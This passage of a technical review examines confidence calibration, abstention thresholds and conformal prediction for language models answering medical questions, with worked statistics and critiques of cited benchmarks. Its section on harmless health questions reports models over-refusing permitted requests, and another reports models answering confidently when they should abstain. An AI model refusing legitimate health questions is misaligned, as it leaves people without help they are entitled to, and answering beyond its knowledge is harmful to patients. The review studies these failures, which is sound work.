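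Coverage at the 5 per cent limit rose to 42.4 per cent with no loss of accuracy. A separate classifier reached 33.6 per cent, so RLCR was a weak baseline. However, the confidence scores may no longer match the probability that an answer is correct. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 average 0.5, well below an accuracy of 73 per cent, so engineers would have to choose the threshold from labelled data instead of calculating it from the relative harms of wrong answers and abstentions.

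A training reward can also cover abstention directly. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, samples several responses to each question. An answer receives a reward for correctness with a weighted Brier penalty. The reward for an abstention depends on the model's reliability, estimated from how many of the other responses were right or wrong. A wrong answer never receives more than −1, even if the model states low confidence.

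### Training stated confidence on medical images

In the closest medical test of these ideas, *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two open vision-language models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to state their confidence in answers to four-option questions about medical images. They trained the models on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA, then tested them on 3,000 other questions from that dataset and 2,000 each from two datasets not used in training, PMC-VQA and the much harder MedXpertQA.

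Each training question came in four versions, with the original image or a black one, and with the original answer options or new wrong options in a different order. The original model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers, a, became the target for its confidence. The training loss had four parts:

- A Brier loss, (c − a)², moves the confidence c towards the share of right answers.
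- An anchor loss, (c − 0.5)², discourages extreme confidence.
- An alignment loss penalises a change in confidence between two versions that doesn't match the change in accuracy. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time with the image and 30 per cent without it, its confidence should also fall by 0.6.
- A KL divergence keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy of the original.

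The anchor is a regulariser that pulls confidence towards 0.5 whether or not the answer is correct. With weight λ on the Brier loss and 1 − λ on the anchor, their weighted sum is lowest when confidence equals λa + (1 − λ) × 0.5. For MedGemma, Senoglu and colleagues chose λ = 0.2, which gives the anchor a weight of 0.8 and would keep confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 if the alignment loss didn't counteract it.

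| Model and test set | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.146 to 0.184 | 0.628 to 0.926 | 70.5% to 80.5% |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.445 to 0.097 | 0.533 to 0.640 | 45.5% to 46.3% |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.656 to 0.184 | 0.486 to 0.514 | 23.8% to 23.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 0.381 to 0.136 | 0.567 to 0.884 | 58.7% to 66.0% |
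| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 0.504 to 0.058 | 0.517 to 0.703 | 48.8% to 49.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 0.790 to 0.314 | 0.501 to 0.487 | 19.8% to 19.4% |

On OmniMedVQA, MedGemma's discrimination improved greatly while its calibration got slightly worse. Its stated confidence averaged 0.72 on right answers and 0.32 on wrong ones. That works out to 0.64 overall, 16 points below its accuracy. The strong anchor is a likely cause of this underconfidence.

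Most of the gain in discrimination was limited to questions like those in the training set. AUROC was much lower on PMC-VQA, and on MedXpertQA no method in the comparison did better than chance.

Removing the alignment loss lowered MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA from 0.926 to 0.736. Removing the KL term from the loss lowered its accuracy on PMC-VQA by 15 points, so training a model to state its confidence can make its answers less accurate if nothing constrains them.

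Senoglu and colleagues also simulated abstention with a threshold of 6 on a scale of 1 to 10. Out of 100 OmniMedVQA cases, the trained MedGemma answered about 74 and got 3 wrong, a selective risk of about 4 per cent. On MedXpertQA, it gave 25 wrong answers per 100 cases, compared with 76 for the original model. Its AUROC there was near 0.5, so the reduction came mostly from answering fewer questions, and roughly three-quarters of the answers it still gave were probably wrong.

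*CARE* (2026) describes another confidence reward for medical image questions, which favours high confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Whether such a reward produces calibrated confidence depends on its exact formula. For example, if the reward were c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, the best policy would be to state a confidence of 1 whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50 per cent.

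Senoglu and colleagues come close to combining distillation, regularisation and abstention in full, since their models learn to output in one pass what previously took ten sampled answers to find. A limited search of preprints found no study that does the same for written medical questions, only work on separate parts, such as the abstention benchmark of Machcha and colleagues. The search did not cover medical journals, so such a study may exist.

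## How the abstention threshold is set and checked

A hospital that trusts its student's calibration can calculate the threshold from how harmful it considers errors and abstentions to be. But calibration often fails, so it is safer to choose the threshold by counting the student's errors on labelled questions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) took this approach with image classifiers, partly because in many applications it is hard to put meaningful numbers on those harms. The hospital only has to set a target, for example that at most 5 per cent of the answers its users see may be wrong. The method uses the confidence scores only to rank the answers, so a badly calibrated student can still meet the target if it tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

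### From labelled questions to a threshold

1. Fix the target selective risk, the level of confidence and a short list of thresholds before looking at the calibration set.
2. Collect labelled questions that resemble those the system will receive and that nobody has used to train or adjust the student.
3. Run the final student on them, with the prompt and settings it will have in use, and record each confidence score and whether the answer was right.
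4. Take the highest threshold on the list. Count the answers above it (n) and the wrong ones among them (k).
5. From n and k, compute an upper confidence bound on the selective risk.
6. If the bound is no higher than the target, repeat steps 4 and 5 with the next threshold down. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the system should not answer at all.

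For 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is the value b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j) = 0.05,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only 5 per cent. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Here is an invented example with 500 calibration questions and a target of 5 per cent:

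| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed selective risk | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 3.7% | pass |
| 0.95 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | pass |
| 0.90 | 220 | 5 | 2.3% | 4.7% | pass |
| 0.85 | 270 | 9 | 3.3% | 5.7% | fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 350 | 10 | 2.9% | 4.8% | not tested |

The system uses a threshold of 0.90 and answers 44 per cent of the questions. The 95 per cent confidence level applies to the procedure for setting the threshold, not to individual answers. If many hospitals each drew their own calibration set and followed this procedure, at most 5 per cent of them would choose a threshold whose true selective risk is above the target.

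### How many questions the bound needs

Suppose the true selective risk is 5 per cent. Each answer is then right with probability 0.95, and n answers in a row are all right with probability 0.95^n. For a perfect run to count as evidence at 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

So the hospital needs 59 answered questions if none of the answers is wrong. It needs 93 if one is wrong and 124 if two are, according to the formula for b. With 1,000 answered questions, up to 38 answers can be wrong, or 3.8 per cent.

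These numbers count only answered questions, so at 44 per cent coverage, getting 59 answers takes about 134 labelled questions. The numbers are also minimums, and a good system can easily fail such a small test. If its true selective risk is 2 per cent, it has a 30 per cent chance (0.98^59) of getting all 59 answers right. With 124 answers and two errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to 55 per cent.

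The test soon requires more questions than small specialties can supply. Testoni and Calixto's clinical psychology set had 106 questions. If a system answered half of them without error, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 5.5 per cent. If a disease accounts for one question in 1,000 and the system answers 40 per cent of those, it would take about 147,500 incoming questions to supply 59 answers. Pooling rare diseases with other questions makes the test feasible but gives little information about the system's accuracy on those diseases. If one such disease makes up 1 per cent of the answered questions, the system could get all of those answers wrong and still meet an overall error target of 5 per cent.

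### Why several thresholds need a correction

Each test has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing a threshold that is too low. If a team tested 20 such thresholds, each on separate data, the chance that at least one would pass is up to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. The chance is smaller when the tests share a calibration set, because their results overlap, but it can still be well above 5 per cent.

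The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5 per cent by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25 per cent, which requires 117 error-free answers instead of 59. Each of the five thresholds in the table would have to pass at 1 per cent, and none does, so the system would have to abstain on every question.

The six steps above avoid this by using fixed-sequence testing, a method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). It tests the thresholds in order, each at the full 5 per cent level, and stops at the first failure. A threshold is bad if its true selective risk exceeds the target. The procedure can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent, however many thresholds come after it.

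The order in which thresholds are tested must be chosen without using the calibration data, and a poor first choice ends the search early. A first threshold that only 40 answers exceed can never pass at a 5 per cent target, even if all 40 are right. In an experiment on photographs, where the target was 15 per cent, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that fewer than 25 calibration images exceeded.

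Choosing the lowest threshold whose observed error meets the target is much riskier than requiring an upper confidence bound on the error to meet it. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tested both methods on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions, with a target of 15 per cent. Without the bound, the error rate on answered test questions exceeded the target in 72 per cent of 100 random splits for Llama-3.1-8B and 65 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. With a Clopper–Pearson bound, the figures were 2 and 1 per cent.

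The direction of this result is as expected, but the exact figures are doubtful. With a threshold that let it answer 50 per cent of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B reportedly had an error rate of 17.4 per cent, or 8.7 wrong answers per 100 questions asked. With the Clopper–Pearson threshold, it answered 54.9 per cent with an error rate of 11.6 per cent, or 6.4 wrong answers per 100 asked. Both thresholds were applied to the same scores, so answering more questions can't reduce the number of wrong answers. At least one of the rows is therefore probably mistaken.

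### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a popular alternative that produces a set of possible answers instead of one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the basic version. Each calibration question gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. The scores are sorted from lowest to highest. With n calibration questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

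With 499 calibration questions and α = 0.1, q is the 450th smallest score. If q is 0.75, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.25. For the diabetes question without the kidney result, the student gave metformin 0.61 and linagliptin 0.28, so the set contains both. A system that answers only when the set has exactly one member would abstain. Machcha and colleagues use conformal prediction to measure uncertainty on medical multiple-choice questions.

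If the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same distribution, the set contains the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model gives large sets. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, which is different from coverage meaning the share of questions answered.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, 500 have a set with one answer and 500 have a set with two or more. If every larger set contains the correct answer and 100 of the single answers are wrong, then 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the correct answer, which meets a 90 per cent guarantee. But the system answers only the 500 questions with one answer in the set, and it gets 20 per cent of them wrong.

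Selective risk can be as high as α divided by the share of questions answered. To keep it to 5 per cent while answering half the questions, a hospital would need α = 0.025, but a smaller α makes the prediction sets larger, so fewer of them contain a single answer. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs the scores so that more sets contain one answer. This would let a system answer more questions, but it would still guarantee only marginal coverage.

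### Methods that control selective risk directly

The Clopper–Pearson procedure controls the error rate among answered questions, and several recent methods aim at the same target with fewer labelled questions or weaker promises. They differ greatly in how much evidence they ask for. The table shows the smallest number of answered questions with which a single threshold passes at a 5 per cent target:

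| Rule | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error only | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Linear expectation constraint (LEC) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 95% confidence | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Hoeffding, 95% confidence | 600 | 639 | 677 |

The Hoeffding bound adds √(ln 20 / 2n) to the observed error rate, a margin that is easy to compute but larger than necessary when errors are rare. Dong and Shinnou (2026) compared it with the Clopper–Pearson bound in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, using seven language models and semantic entropy as the score. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, with a 5 per cent error target, no threshold met the target under the Hoeffding bound in any of 100 splits for six of the models. With Clopper–Pearson, Llama-3.1-8B answered 72 per cent of the questions and got 4.2 per cent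 of those wrong, compared with 11.5 per cent when it answered everything.

The theorem for Dong and Shinnou's method, CIC, is valid, but it assumes a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a Bonferroni correction. Their printed algorithm instead tests every score in the calibration set at the full 5 per cent level and continues after failures. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but fixed-sequence testing can omit the correction only if it stops at the first failure. In the invented example, their algorithm would continue past the failure at 0.85 and choose 0.80.

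Their results also show a limit of valid procedures. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the procedure found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5 per cent target in only 14 of 100 splits, and selective risk in those 14 averaged 5.5 per cent. Under the guarantee, finding no threshold counts as a success. When thresholds are rarely found for a model, the few that are found may be mostly luck. A hospital that gets a threshold after several failed attempts should therefore distrust it.

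LEC keeps a running total in which every right answer above the threshold subtracts α and every wrong one adds 1 − α. With α = 0.05, one error cancels 19 right answers. The rule picks the lowest threshold at which the total is −1 or less. LEC requires less evidence because it aims only to keep the selective risk at the target on average over all possible calibration sets. If ten hospitals each calibrated their own system and answered the same number of questions, nine could have a selective risk of 2 per cent and one a risk of 30 per cent, and the average would be 4.8 per cent.

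Even that average is not guaranteed. The total can rise or fall as the threshold drops, and the usual proofs require it to move in one direction. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which LEC exceeds its target. Lin and Dong tried to stabilise the rule by requiring the corrected total to be below zero at every stricter threshold too. As printed, their rule could hardly ever return a threshold, because with a target of 15 per cent the total has to fall to about −0.85 even at the strictest threshold, where a single right answer lowers it only to −0.15.

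Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead adds an allowance for instability, which depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration question is removed. With 1,000 questions and a 5 per cent target, the allowance is about 0.95 percentage points if the largest movement averages five places in the ranking. Wang and colleagues show that this allowance has to be divided by coverage, so a system that answers only 20 per cent of the questions could have a selective risk of almost 10 per cent.

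Their own method, SC-LEC, starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and lowers it past a limited number of calibration questions. This limit can be very tight. For example, suppose the system answers half the questions at the starting threshold and gets 3 per cent of those wrong. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5 per cent target, the direct version of SC-LEC can lower the threshold past only seven more questions. Its tests used general knowledge, reasoning and science questions. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets, so the Clopper–Pearson procedure gives a more useful guarantee for a hospital that will set its threshold once and keep it.

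### Separate thresholds by specialty or severity

A single threshold for all questions works poorly when the same confidence corresponds to different error rates in different groups of questions. In the earlier kidney example, 28 per cent of dosing answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 were wrong, compared with 8 per cent of other answers at that confidence. A higher threshold for dosing questions would withhold more of those answers without affecting the others, if the system can recognise a dosing question before it answers.

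ProbeGuard, a system for medical exam questions described in *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), uses separate thresholds for two groups of questions, defined by how the model's answers came to agree, not by specialty. The system samples eight answers and, if they disagree, retrieves documents and tries again for up to eight rounds. The first group contains questions on which all eight answers agree on the first try, and the second contains those that reach agreement later. The system abstains on the rest.

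In the first group, where the model's answers are unanimous, an agreement score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On MedQA, 100 of the group's 746 answers were wrong, and all 746 had the same score. ProbeGuard therefore retrieves evidence against the unanimous answer, asks the model again eight times, and checks whether the eight explanations support one another. When given the opposing evidence, the model changed wrong answers 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the time and right ones 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the time. ProbeGuard then sets each group's threshold using exact binomial tests with a Bonferroni correction.

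With a target error rate of 15 per cent, ProbeGuard answered 55.3 per cent of the unanimous questions, and 9.0 per cent of those answers were wrong. Answering all the unanimous questions would also have met the target, since only 13.4 per cent of the answers were wrong. ProbeGuard withheld nearly half of them largely because the calibration set was too small to prove that the overall error rate was below 15 per cent. Distinguishing 13.4 per cent from 15 per cent takes well over 1,000 labelled questions. Wang, Wang and Yang report that the share answered rises to nine in ten as calibration questions from the same domain accumulate.

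Setting a separate threshold for each group requires much more labelled data. Twenty specialties need at least 20 × 59 = 1,180 error-free answers if each has its own 95 per cent guarantee. If the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that all 20 thresholds are safe at once, each specialty needs 117 error-free answers, or 2,340 in total. At 50 per cent coverage, getting 2,340 answers takes 4,680 labelled questions.

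Setting separate targets by severity also takes more labelled questions, because stricter targets need more evidence. A hospital might accept a selective risk of 5 per cent for minor complaints but only 1 per cent for questions where a mistake could be fatal. Verifying the 1 per cent target takes 299 answers without an error, because the chance of that happening at a 1 per cent error rate is 0.99^299, just under 0.05. Separate thresholds make sense for a few large or dangerous groups. If a group has too few labelled questions, the system can send all of that group's questions to a clinician until there are enough.

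### What breaks the guarantee, and how to notice

The binomial calculation assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution. Questions from new hospitals or patient groups violate this assumption. For example, if engineers set a threshold on exam questions, its guarantee doesn't apply to questions from a ward, nor does a guarantee from an adult hospital apply in a children's hospital. Some methods adjust for a known change in the mix of questions, and *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) mentions a version of conformal risk control for data that don't all come from one distribution. But these methods can't correct for a difference nobody has measured.

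A sudden change in coverage or in the spread of confidence scores is a warning sign that can be detected without labels. It can miss the most dangerous case, in which the student is wrong more often but just as confident as before. To detect that, clinicians have to check a random sample of answered questions, grouped by hospital, specialty and patient group. Clinicians also answer the questions on which the student abstains, which provides labels without extra work, but these can't replace the sample because they don't measure the errors that reached users.

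Suppose clinicians check 100 answers a month and raise an alarm if they find ten or more errors. If the true selective risk is 5 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is 2.8 per cent in any month and 29 per cent over a year. If the risk has doubled to 10 per cent, each monthly check has a 55 per cent chance of raising the alarm. With a smaller sample, clinicians would often miss the change for months, which is a serious problem for rare diseases.

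A model update can shift every score, as label smoothing did when it turned a confidence of 0.95 into 0.88. A new prompt or sampling temperature can do the same. Engineers can detect this by running a fixed set of questions after every change and comparing the answers and scores with the previous ones. If they differ, the evidence for the old threshold no longer applies, and the hospital has to repeat the whole procedure of setting and checking the threshold with the changed system. If the model is commercial, either the vendor has to announce updates or the hospital has to run the fixed set every day.

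Repeated tuning on the calibration set has the same effect as testing many thresholds without a correction. If a team tries ten versions of the student and keeps the one with the lowest bound, all ten count as tests. The team can track how often this happens by logging every run on the calibration set. To measure the resulting gap between the error rates on the calibration set and on fresh questions, the team should keep a final test set that it uses only once.

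Wrong reference answers can distort the bound in either direction. If the answer key is wrong on 2 per cent of the questions, even a perfect student has only a 30 per cent chance of getting 59 of them marked right in a row, so the test is too strict. The test is too lenient if the student has memorised wrong answers from a public exam set, because those mistakes are marked right. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) develops corrections for conformal prediction when the calibration labels are unreliable.

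To find wrong labels, two clinicians can independently re-mark a random sample without seeing the key or the student's answer. The sample must include answers that match the key. If the clinicians recheck only the apparent errors, they can remove errors from the count but never add any, and the bound will be too low.

When monitoring triggers an alarm, raising the threshold is only a temporary fix. Doing so usually lowers the selective risk, but can increase it if the new errors are among the student's most confident answers. It is safer to stop answering the affected group of questions and send them to clinicians, whose answers can then serve as labels for a new calibration set.

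## How medical models behave when they may abstain

A threshold makes a system abstain whether or not the model would have declined on its own. Several benchmarks instead leave the decision to the model by including abstention among the possible replies to a medical question. Most models rarely abstained, even when the question lacked information they needed to answer it. Yet many current models refuse harmless health questions, for reasons largely unrelated to uncertainty.

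### Four versions of the same question

Machcha and colleagues presented MedAbstain, their benchmark of clinical questions with missing details, at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. It contains 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, and each comes in four versions:

- the original question
- the original with an extra option to abstain, placed at random among the answers
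- the question with a key detail removed
- the question with the detail removed and the extra option added.

To remove a detail, GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in the question, picked the one most needed to reach the correct answer, and rewrote the question without it, leaving the answer key unchanged.

The researchers measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, which contain more plausible answers when a model is less certain. They used 30 per cent of the questions to set the cut-off for a 90 per cent guarantee and tested the models on the rest. Their main finding is that offering the option to abstain raised uncertainty much more than removing a detail did. A doctor would be more affected by a missing detail, such as a kidney result, than by an extra answer option. However, adding an option can by itself enlarge the prediction sets.

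### Does the extra option create uncertainty?

With a cut-off of 0.25, the prediction set for the diabetes question without the kidney result contained metformin (0.61) and linagliptin (0.28). If an option to abstain is added and receives 30 per cent of the probability on every question, metformin falls to 0.43 and linagliptin to 0.20. The correct answer to every calibration question is still a drug, so its probability also falls by 30 per cent, and the cut-off drops to 0.175. The prediction set grows to three members (metformin, linagliptin and abstention), although the relative probabilities of the two drugs haven't changed.

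The tables published by Machcha and colleagues can be used to check how much this matters. These are average set sizes for some of the models on MedQA, where the original questions have five options. The prompts contained no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Set size, original | Set size, option added | Set size, detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
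| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 2.93 | 4.44 | 3.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45% | 3.89 | 5.05 | 4.10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29% | 4.38 | 5.32 | 4.46 |

The extra option had a larger effect than the missing detail in 15 of the 21 models tested this way, but the missing detail had the larger effect in the four most accurate models. Weak models already include most of the options in their sets, so a missing detail can't enlarge those sets much, but a sixth option can.

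A rough correction is to divide each set size by the number of options. Adding the extra option then increased the share of options in the set for only 8 of the 21 models, whereas removing a detail increased it for 19, which reverses the headline finding. The correction is imperfect because a model that gave the new option no probability would usually leave it out of the set. A better experiment would compare adding the abstention option with adding an irrelevant sixth drug.

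Machcha and colleagues also used adaptive prediction sets, which show the problem more clearly. An option's score is the sum of the probabilities of all options at least as probable as that one. If a model gives the correct answer, linagliptin, a probability of 0.9999, its score is 0.9999. A model that is usually confident and right therefore ends up with a cut-off very close to 1 and sets that contain nearly every option. GPT-4.1's adaptive sets averaged 4.55 of the five options on the original questions. The average rose to 5.63 with a sixth option and barely changed, at 4.52, when a detail was missing.

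Some of the step-by-step reasoning results are too unreliable to use. GPT-4.1-nano's sets grew from exactly 5.00 options to exactly 6.00 when the abstention option was added, so they contained every option both times. Its accuracy in these runs was 25 per cent, compared with 54 per cent without the reasoning prompt. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o without worked examples, the published accuracy and set sizes are identical to four decimal places for complete and incomplete questions, so the same results were probably entered twice.

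The benchmark also gives little evidence for its conclusion that reasoning doesn't help models abstain. The researchers asked models to explain their reasoning step by step but then told them to output only the option, so a model that followed the last instruction wrote no reasoning. They also scored a single answer token.

### How often the models abstained

Set sizes are an indirect measure. How often a model picked the abstention option is easier to interpret, especially when compared across complete and incomplete questions, because a model that recognises missing information should abstain much more often on the incomplete ones. The table gives abstention rates on MedQA, again without the reasoning prompt.

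| Model | Complete, no examples | Incomplete, no examples | Complete, four examples | Incomplete, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 48.9% | 12.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.9% | 39.0% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 13.2% | 6.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Phi-4 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without examples, Qwen3-0.6B abstained often, but slightly less often when a detail was missing, so its abstentions did not indicate caution about incomplete questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 almost always answered. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models that exactly one option was correct and asking them to make their best effort to select it.

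All four GPT models have a recorded abstention rate of zero in every run. GPT-4.1 may strongly favour medical answers over abstention, but this explanation is less plausible for GPT-4.1-nano in the failed reasoning runs. Its accuracy there was close to guessing, and random choice among the six options would have selected abstention about one time in six. The zeros may therefore partly reflect how the program recorded the answers.

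Machcha and colleagues conclude that worked examples have a negligible effect on abstention, but for some models the effect was large. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on incomplete questions more than doubled, from 13.2 to 28.9 per cent, while its rate on complete questions fell slightly. However, the researchers drew the examples for incomplete questions from a pool in which about a quarter of the answers were "abstain", and those for complete questions from a pool in which abstention was never correct. The models could therefore have learned from the examples how often to abstain, rather than how to recognise missing information.

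Annotators checked 49 of the incomplete questions. For 38 of them, or 78 per cent, they thought a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests. A clinician could reasonably have answered the other 11 anyway, so removing a key fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable. The Qwen models abstained on only 5 of the 38, and on 2 of the 11 where abstaining wasn't necessary.

Machcha and colleagues take the 5 appropriate abstentions out of 7 as a sign that the model rarely abstains without reason. But 78 per cent of abstentions made at random on these questions would be appropriate, slightly more than the model's 71 per cent. The model failed to abstain on most of the questions that called for it, and seven abstentions are too few to show whether it could tell which questions those were.

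### When the correct answer is missing

Another way to create a question that a model should not answer is to delete the correct option. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) did this with standard medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain". The resulting benchmark, MedQAbstain, treats abstention as a safety-critical clinical decision. The study varied the conditions for abstaining, the complexity of the wrong options and the type of input, and also asked the models how confident they were. Leading models rarely abstained in any of these settings, even when the question itself was hidden.

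*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* reports a similar test of five leading models. With the correct option deleted, so that any choice was wrong, the models still chose an option on 55 to 81 per cent of 500 MedQA questions and 53 to 82 per cent of 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, another medical question set. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the rate for all the models but did not bring it to zero.

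Removing the correct option tests whether a model will reject a bad list of options, not whether it recognises clinical uncertainty. If linagliptin is deleted from the full diabetes question, which gives the filtration rate of 22, a doctor would see that none of the remaining drugs is a good choice and would prescribe something else. Declining counts as abstention because the question can't be answered as worded, but the doctor isn't uncertain about the patient. In the version with the missing kidney result, the correct drug is on the list and the doctor can't tell which one it is.

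The difference matters for a threshold on softmax probabilities, because softmax only compares the listed options with one another. Suppose a student's scores are 3 for linagliptin, −1 for metformin and −4 for each of the other two drugs. Linagliptin's probability is 0.98 and metformin's is 0.02. If linagliptin is deleted and the other scores stay the same, metformin's probability rises to 0.91. The student has correctly scored metformin as a poor choice, but metformin would now pass a threshold of 0.9. A student that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions could still fail to abstain every time the correct option is deleted.

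Hiding the question is a purer test of uncertainty because medical knowledge doesn't help, but it doesn't resemble a real consultation. A model that answers anyway may have learned that multiple-choice tests always require a choice. That habit would be concerning if a hospital used the same format, but it doesn't show that the model would invent a diagnosis for a patient who had said nothing.

Open-ended questions are closer to practice because they offer no list of options. In the premature closure study, the models gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30 per cent of 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations checked by physicians. The rate was 78 per cent on 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke such answers. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions, but even 30 per cent is far too high for a system that patients would use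 without supervision.

### When models refuse harmless questions

A model can also over-refuse, which means declining requests that would have been safe to answer. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 31,920 health prompts. The language model Kimi-K2 rewrote 2,306 harmful prompts, on subjects such as self-harm, drug abuse, medical misinformation and health privacy, into prompts meant to sound suspicious but have a harmless purpose. The benchmark includes only the rewritten prompts that at least four of seven moderation models judged harmless.

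The hardest subset, Hard-1K, consists of prompts that at least 10 of 30 tested models refused. These are some of the refusal rates:

| Model | Refusal rate on Hard-1K |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% |
| BioMistral-7B | 10.3% |
| Meditron-7B | 6.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% |

The models that refused the most harmful prompts, such as GPT-5 and GPT-OSS, also tended to refuse the most harmless ones. Most of the models specialised in medicine refused few prompts of either kind. Qwen-Max refused almost no harmless prompts, and about 70 per cent of its replies gave at least a partial answer, but it was worse at rejecting harmful prompts than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Meditron-7B also refused few prompts, but fewer than 10 per cent of its replies were useful, so a low refusal rate does not show that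 a model is helpful.

We can infer little from these rates about how often models refuse ordinary health questions. A prompt entered the subset only if at least 10 of the 30 models refused it, so the average refusal rate had to be at least 33 per cent, and it was 42 per cent.

It's also doubtful that all the prompts are harmless. Human annotators checked a sample of the original harmful prompts and their categories, but only moderation models judged whether the rewritten prompts were safe. One rewritten prompt asks how to reinterpret the colours in images of a skin lesion so that they support an "illusory" story about a mole. Fifteen models refused, and a doctor might well refuse too, since the request sounds like a plan to fabricate evidence. The language model that judged the replies could also label a prompt as having malicious intent, and the published results include prompts with that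 label.

The researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can count a cautious but useful answer as a refusal. They report that GPT-5 refused about two-thirds of the prompts and also had a high rate of partial or full answers. These results are hard to reconcile unless some of the responses counted as refusals contained real help.

These refusals are mostly for safety, so better uncertainty estimates wouldn't prevent them. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, refused 74 per cent of the prompts related to biological or chemical harm but only 23 per cent of those related to unqualified medical advice. Its medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. A regularised student could withhold just as many harmless answers if training had made it underconfident. A hospital would need to record the reason for each refusal, because lowering the confidence threshold could reduce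 refusals caused by underconfidence but not those made for safety.

An audit in *BMJ Open* found only two refusals among 250 answers from five chatbots, and reviewers rated 124 of the answers (49.6 per cent) as problematic. The audit used chatbot versions from February 2025 and prompts chosen to strain them, so it doesn't show how often current models give bad answers to typical questions. Its results are compatible with those of Health-ORSC-Bench, because a chatbot can refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous and still give a poor answer to one that sounds routine.

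### Passing the question to a person

An abstention is useful only if it has a sensible follow-up. The simplest is to send the question to a clinician, but a model that says only "I don't know" discards everything it has worked out. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) presents a system that adds guidance when it defers a case, though its task is detecting disorders mentioned in radiology reports rather than answering medical questions.

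The method distils a 70-billion-parameter teacher model into a 13-billion-parameter student. For each report, the teacher gave the probability of a disorder and the best reason for and against it. The researchers discarded teacher answers that contradicted the experts' labels or were badly written, and trained the student on the rest. They also trained a small classifier to predict the disorder from the student's hidden states. The system defers the cases whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 and shows the two reasons to the person who takes over.

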